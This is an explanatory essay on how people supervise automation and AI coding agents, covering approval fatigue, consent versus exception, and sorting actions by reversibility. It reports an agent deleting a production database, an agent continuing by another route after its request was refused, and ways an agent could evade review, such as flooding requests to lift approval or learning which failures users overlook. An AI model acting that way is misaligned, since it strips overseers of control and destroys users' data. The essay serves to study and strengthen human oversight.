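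More reliable automation can leave operators less able to take over, because they get less practice. An operator who takes over only once a year may have forgotten how. As the automation improves, an employer may therefore have to spend more on training for the remaining cases.

Low workload is not necessarily a good sign either. A supervisor with too little to do (underload) may start doing something else, as the drivers in partly automated cars did.

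Average workload can hide underload and overload in the same shift. Suppose a supervisor used to be busy 50% of the time throughout every hour. New automation leaves her busy 10% of the time for 50 minutes and 100% of the time for the other ten, when several drones need her at once. Her average workload has fallen from 50% to 25%, which would look like an improvement in a study that reported only averages. But she now spends most of the hour with too little to do and the rest with no spare capacity.

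The experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis provide little evidence about how skills decline over time. They measured how well people took over after working with automation in a study, often on tasks they had only just learned. People who did badly could have lost track of the situation, which can happen within minutes. Forgetting how to do the job could take months, and a study would have to follow people for that long to detect it.

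A supervisor of coding agents could lose skills in much the same way. If agents fix every ordinary bug, she gets only the bugs they can't fix, which are likely to be the hardest, and she has less practice. She could keep up her skills by fixing a few ordinary bugs herself each week. If agents save her ten hours a week and she spends two of them on this practice, the net saving is eight hours.

### Moving work to a quieter time

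Postponing work can make the peaks more manageable and the quiet periods less dull, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of work. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this approach for AI tools that monitor computer networks. These tools write step-by-step explanations of suspicious events faster than any person can read them.

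One example is a submarine sailor who handles contacts and weapons while also watching a security display for nearly a thousand networked devices. The display lists hidden malware alongside outdated printer software, and some alerts never clear because the problem that triggers them came with the system. The sailor learns to ignore the display, even though an AI tool has in principle given her everything she needs to oversee it.

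The proposed system estimates the crew's load from what the submarine is doing, without sensors on anyone's body. Load counts as high if a torpedo is in the water or if the submarine is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 other vessels, or has made at least three manoeuvres in the past hour. When load is high, the system handles more of the low-value alerts itself and shows the sailor only the most important steps of the riskiest explanations. When load is low, it gives her more to review in full, which should also preserve her skill.

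The system estimates the risk of a network attack separately, since a submarine can be busy and safe from intruders at the same time. While the submarine evades a torpedo with no outside connection, for example, the crew have no attention to spare, but a new network attack is unlikely. The system should show more alerts during a routine exchange of messages, when the crew have time and an attack is more likely.

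Like Brand and Schulte's task model, this method could detect a busy period before anyone falls behind, but it doesn't account for differences between people. An attacker might also manipulate it. Conklin and colleagues warn that an attack can affect alert volume, so they exclude some alert counts from their rules, but elsewhere they list alert volume as an input. If the system treated a flood of harmless alerts as high load, it could hide more of the alerts that follow.

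Conklin and colleagues did not test the system with operators. They call their central claim, that conditions on board predict how well people review alerts, a hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is right, the system would also need to reduce the work, or at least spread it better. Every alert it handles goes into a log for later inspection, and it regularly makes people review some alerts it could have handled itself. These safeguards are sensible, but they take people's time.

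### What surveys and company records cannot show

Workplace figures often look like direct evidence of overload. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI. According to the report, security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and consider 83% false. At two minutes each, reading all the alerts would take about 149 hours a day, or almost 19 eight-hour shifts.

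These figures show that teams get too many alerts, but not how much harm this does. Of the 4,484 alerts, about 762 would be genuine, and teams would deal with about 1,480, so they could be dealing with every genuine alert or with none. The figures also come from a company that sells tools for detecting attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

Surveys also can't easily show whether overseeing AI makes people tired. If people who oversee many agents report more mental fatigue than their colleagues, overseeing agents may be the cause. But managers may also have given agents to the teams with the most work, or people who were already exhausted may have turned to agents for help. A survey could also underestimate the effect if the people who found agents most tiring had stopped using them. Surveying the same people again six months later would help, but their jobs may have changed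 in other ways by then.

Records from one company avoid some errors of memory, since software can log how long people spend with each agent. But a log doesn't measure effort, and an hour of checking a risky change may be harder than an hour of writing code. If the time spent managing agents doubles, employees may have taken on more agents, the agents may need more help, or people may have moved from other work to this. Separating these explanations would require at least the total working time and the number of agents. If the company also makes the agents, its employees probably know them unusually well and may have reasons to use them that most people don't.

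A company could get a better answer by giving a new tool first to randomly chosen teams. Half of these teams would keep the same number of agents, and the other half could add as many as they liked. The company would record time per agent, total working time and regular workload ratings in every team, including those still waiting for the tool. If workload fell only in the teams that could not add agents, the tool would have made supervision easier, and the other teams would have offset the benefit by supervising more agents.

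## Keeping human control of critical actions

Deleting a company's production database, which holds its live customer data, can take a single command. Suppose a coding agent clearing out old test data mistakes the production database for a test copy and is about to delete it while its supervisor is busy reading another agent's code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a 2025 news report about an agent that did wipe a production database.

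The supervisor controls this deletion only if four things are true:

- She learns of it before it happens.
- She understands what it would do.
- She can stop or change it.
- She has enough time, attention and knowledge to judge it.

If an agent asks to run a script and shows only its name, the supervisor can refuse, but she may not realise that the script deletes customer records. If 40 other requests are waiting, she may not have time to find out.

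### Consent, exception and review afterwards

Management by consent, management by exception and review after the fact give her very different chances of saving the database:

| | Consent | Exception, with 30 seconds to object | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she know in time? | Yes, because the agent waits | Only if she notices within 30 seconds | No |
| Does she understand it? | Only if the request names the database and the effect | The same, but she has less time to find out | Often, because she can see what happened |
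| Can she stop it? | Yes | Until the time runs out | No, but she may have a backup |
| Can she judge it properly? | She can wait until she is free | Only if she is free at that moment | She can choose a quiet hour |
| What if she does nothing? | The database survives | The agent deletes it | The agent has already deleted it |

Under management by exception, much depends on where the supervisor is looking. If no alarm sounds and she checks each session once every two minutes, she has only a one-in-four chance of seeing a 30-second warning.

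If the company has a tested backup that the agent cannot reach, deleting a database causes some hours of disruption instead of a permanent loss. Reviewing deletions afterwards may then be good enough for many databases, though probably not for one that a hospital needs every minute.

Requiring the supervisor's consent looks best for the production database, but refusing a request does not always stop the agent. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. A firmer safeguard is to give the agent an account without permission to delete production data, so that it can't delete the database even if the supervisor approves the command by mistake.

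### Experiments with several vehicles

In 2002, Ruff and others compared management by consent, management by exception and manual control with people in charge of up to four simulated drones. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) report in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that management by consent gave the best situation awareness ratings, the best performance and the most trust.

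It is less clear whether this result held up. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues read a second, 2004 study by Ruff's group as also favouring consent. But Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that a follow-up found no difference. They also object that the studies applied one level of automation to flying, navigation and the mission as a whole, so the results don't show which of these tasks needs a person's consent.

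In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, people whose software fired weapons unless they objected showed signs of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what automation proposes without checking it. Only three people used each version, so the result is a reason for caution but not a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

Requiring the operator's consent doesn't prevent automation bias. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe experiments by Dunlap and others in which combat drones proposed plans and the operator could accept, reject or replace them. Operators got used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and at higher levels of automation the drones attacked more things that were not targets, each time with an operator's approval.

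A veto can give operators little real control in combat, as the US Army's Patriot missile system showed. During the Iraq war, Patriot batteries working by exception, meaning they fired unless an operator vetoed, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. They knew of it in time and had the authority to stop it, but their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training on a very complex system. Requiring their consent instead would have removed the deadline without improving the displays or training, and it might have left them exposed to a real missile while they hesitated.

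Cummings, Bruni and colleagues accept management by exception in at least one case: shutting down a reactor that is close to a dangerous state, where there is little time and the automation has a clear criterion. Unlike firing a missile, shutting down a reactor also usually leaves things safer even if the alarm was false. Management by exception is therefore much better suited to actions that move the system to safety than to actions that could themselves cause a disaster.

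### Approving without looking

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny that occurs when someone has to approve too many requests. It differs from automation bias, which can affect even the first request. Both can leave a supervisor with formal control of an action she has not properly evaluated.

Developers' records suggest that most approvals are close to automatic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in its coding agent, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. When the agent presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time.

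A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, though. If 2 requests in 200 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all requests. To test whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to plant a request that they should refuse.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text had been changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automatic check, a language model that evaluates each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

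Fatigue seems to explain only a small part of why testers missed dangerous commands. They caught about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That is a steep decline, but they were already missing about 83% near the start, when they had little reason to be tired of prompts. Shorter sessions alone would therefore not prevent most of the misses.

Anthropic was arguing for a feature of its own product, and the testers had no database of their own to lose. People might well check commands more carefully when their own work could be destroyed, but they would have to be much more careful to turn 13.6% into an adequate safeguard.

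Many people stop answering permission prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

Experienced users seem to replace approval with interruption. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those who had reached 750. Yet people with more experience interrupted it in about 9% of turns, up from 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.)

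Interrupting is a sensible way to supervise work that can be redone, but a supervisor can't interrupt a one-second deletion in time. People also interrupt mostly for reasons other than stopping such actions. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, which was not significantly different from the 67% among everyone else. A developer can check every line of the finished code and still miss a deletion, because the deletion doesn't show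 up in the code.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use may not fully explain it. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. These figures are self-reported, and the sample does not represent all developers. Still, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

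Scrutiny may decline over months as well as within a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to open-source software. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last. Approvals of human developers' changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

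Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, partly because reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. This is weak evidence because better code would also raise approvals and leave reviewers with less to comment on, and the study did not measure code quality.

People may also approve blindly because the request contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, in 31 the request was uninformative, and some reports involved both. One request was for permission to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but could contain any commands. Even an alert supervisor can't judge that request without opening the file.

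### Do current agents weaken the people who supervise them?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that today's agents depend on human oversight while making people worse at it. Approval fatigue is one part of their argument.

One argument is that people have to supervise agents while they work, because developers cannot test every possible sequence of actions in advance and checking the finished result misses some errors. This is convincing for critical actions, but review afterwards is usually enough for a text edit that anyone can reverse in a second.

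Supervision of this kind requires attention, knowledge of the task and a willingness to question what the agent proposes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current designs make all three harder to sustain. The user wants the job finished but is also supposed to supervise the agent, and she has to piece together what happened from long records that are easier for the agent to process than for her to judge. The testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, which is good evidence for this argument, although the experiment can't separate the effects of bad design from those of low stakes.

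Mitchell and colleagues make a more doubtful claim that long use of AI wears down the overseer's own abilities, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". It is plausible that skills fade without practice, but much of their evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, including an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Someone who supervises four coding agents is doing a different job, and might become better at spotting an agent's typical mistakes. Settling this would require following supervisors over months and testing them with the same planted errors each time.

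Finally, Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever plans are fluent and easy to skim, training will favour such plans, which will get even less scrutiny. An agent might also learn which failures users tend to overlook. They rightly present this only as a risk, because it depends on how developers use approvals in training.

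They also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The rise in interruptions among experienced users suggests some adaptation, but interrupting doesn't help when an action finishes before anyone can step in.

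Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools and explanations can help, but point out that people often don't read explanations closely, and that a wrong explanation can make a wrong action more persuasive. A better display is also no substitute for a break, and it doesn't remove a productivity target that rewards a supervisor for fast approval.

The third objection is that agents will become so well aligned with people's wishes that oversight becomes unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated this, and that people with conflicting needs would want different things from an agent anyway. That reply is sufficient for a company deciding today whether to give an agent access to its database.

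A harder objection is that an automatic check may review actions better than a bored person. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such checks only as a supplement. Anthropic's results are a reason to give them a larger role, but not to rely on them alone. Anthropic's check, as first built, missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

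### Sorting actions by reversibility and stakes

If people can't look closely at every request, it makes sense to save their attention for the few that matter. Suppose a supervisor gets 200 requests a day, 2 of them harmful. If she reviews them all and misses 30% of the harmful ones, she lets through 0.6 a day on average.

Now suppose software picks out 20 requests for her to read, and these contain on average 1.8 of the 2 harmful ones. With only 20 to read, she misses 5% of those 1.8, or 0.09. Another 0.2 are never shown to her, so 0.29 harmful requests get through each day. That is roughly half as many as before, and she reads a tenth as many requests.

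The result depends heavily on the software that does the sorting:

| Share of harmful requests that reach her | Never reviewed | Reviewed but missed | Let through per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 83% | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.86 |

If fewer than about 74% of the harmful requests reach her, she would do better to review everything. The 83% row corresponds to the miss rate in Anthropic's 52 cases. The benefit also disappears if she is no more careful with 20 requests than with 200. At a 30% miss rate, she would let through 0.74 harmful requests a day, more than she did before sorting. A company that introduces sorting should therefore check that people actually read the shorter list.

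These totals count every harmful request equally, which is a serious flaw when one of them might delete the production database. Sorting should therefore consider how bad the result could be and how hard it would be to undo, as well as how likely the request is to be wrong:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Renaming a file that has a saved earlier version: act and keep a record | Sending a colleague a routine message: act within set limits |
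| High stakes | Changing a live setting that someone can quickly restore: exception, with an alert | Deleting the production database: consent |

Anthropic sorts its coding agent's actions in roughly this way. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because the developer can reverse those edits later. An automatic check judges most other actions, including commands and anything that reaches outside the project. In Anthropic's test, this check blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

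Whether an action can be undone depends on its target and the target's current condition, as well as the type of action. Sending code to the team's private store is routine, but sending the same code to a public site may reveal secrets permanently. A command that resets a project to an earlier version is harmless unless someone has unsaved work there. The sorter has to check both the target and its condition, and the supervisor needs that information too. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission requests show whether the action can be undone.

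A few actions are important enough to go on a fixed list that always requires the supervisor's approval, whatever the software estimates. For a software company, the list might include deleting production data, deleting backups and changing who has access. The software could add other requests to the supervisor's queue but could never remove requests for the listed actions. This may not add much work. Using its own model, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible, and many of those would be minor, such as emails to customers.

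With so few critical requests, the supervisor can take several minutes to review each one. The request should name the database and state how many customer records it holds and when someone last tested the backup. Before she sees the agent's proposal, she could also write down which database she expects it to delete. Mitchell and colleagues recommend committing in advance like this because people tend to agree with a recommendation once they have read it.

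An approval should cover only the action the supervisor approved. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automatic check had let through, and in most cases the check had detected the danger but misclassified the action as already approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Permission to clear out test data should not extend to everything the agent believes is test data.

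### When the supervisor is overloaded

Under Horvitz's rule, an agent may stop asking a busy supervisor altogether. For critical actions, this would remove the check just when she is least likely to notice a mistake.

Lifting the approval requirement whenever the supervisor is overloaded could exempt a large share of critical actions, even if she is rarely overloaded. Suppose she is overloaded 10% of the time, but 40% of critical actions fall in those periods because the emergencies that overload her also call for drastic measures. Those 40% would then not need her approval. A faulty agent could also get the requirement lifted by sending so many requests that the system classes her as overloaded.

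The system can still lighten the supervisor's other work to give her time for the decision that only she can make. If that isn't enough, it has several ways to deal with the critical action itself.

The simplest option is to pause the action until a person can review it, since even deleting a database can usually wait a few hours. The system should not treat an unanswered request as approved, however long it waits.

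A vehicle can't always stop where it is, so it needs a safe state. A drone can hover or fly home, and a driverless truck can pull off the road. Software can also have a safe state. Anthropic's agent stops and alerts the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and if there is no user, the process ends.

A second person can take over the decision, provided she has the authority, the background and the time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest sharing long or high-stakes oversight between people in shifts, and choosing reviewers who gain nothing from approval. A colleague might also review the request alongside the supervisor. If each misses 30% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%. If both rely on the same misleading summary, they could both miss close to 30%. The second reviewer should therefore look at the actual command and database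 before reading the first reviewer's opinion.

Sometimes waiting is also a critical decision. If the only rescue boat has five minutes to reach a house before the water closes the road to the landing, neither sending it nor holding it is safe. The team should decide before the mission who chooses when the supervisor can't, and what the boat does if nobody answers. People then still make the choice, although earlier and with less information. They would lose that choice if an agent made its own rule during the emergency.

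### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and remain alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse the output.

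These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A coding agent that could delete a company's database would often fall outside Article 14, because the high-risk category depends mainly on what a system is for.

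Article 14 mostly covers what overseers are able to do. Anthropic's testers were able to refuse the dangerous command, but most approved it. A company can test whether its supervisors would do better by planting harmless copies of dangerous requests among the real ones, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and counting how many they approve.

It takes at least 59 planted requests, all caught, to be reasonably confident that a supervisor misses fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, because one who misses 5% still has about a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row. At two planted requests a week, such a test takes almost seven months. Pooling the results of several supervisors is faster, but a good average could hide one person who approves everything.
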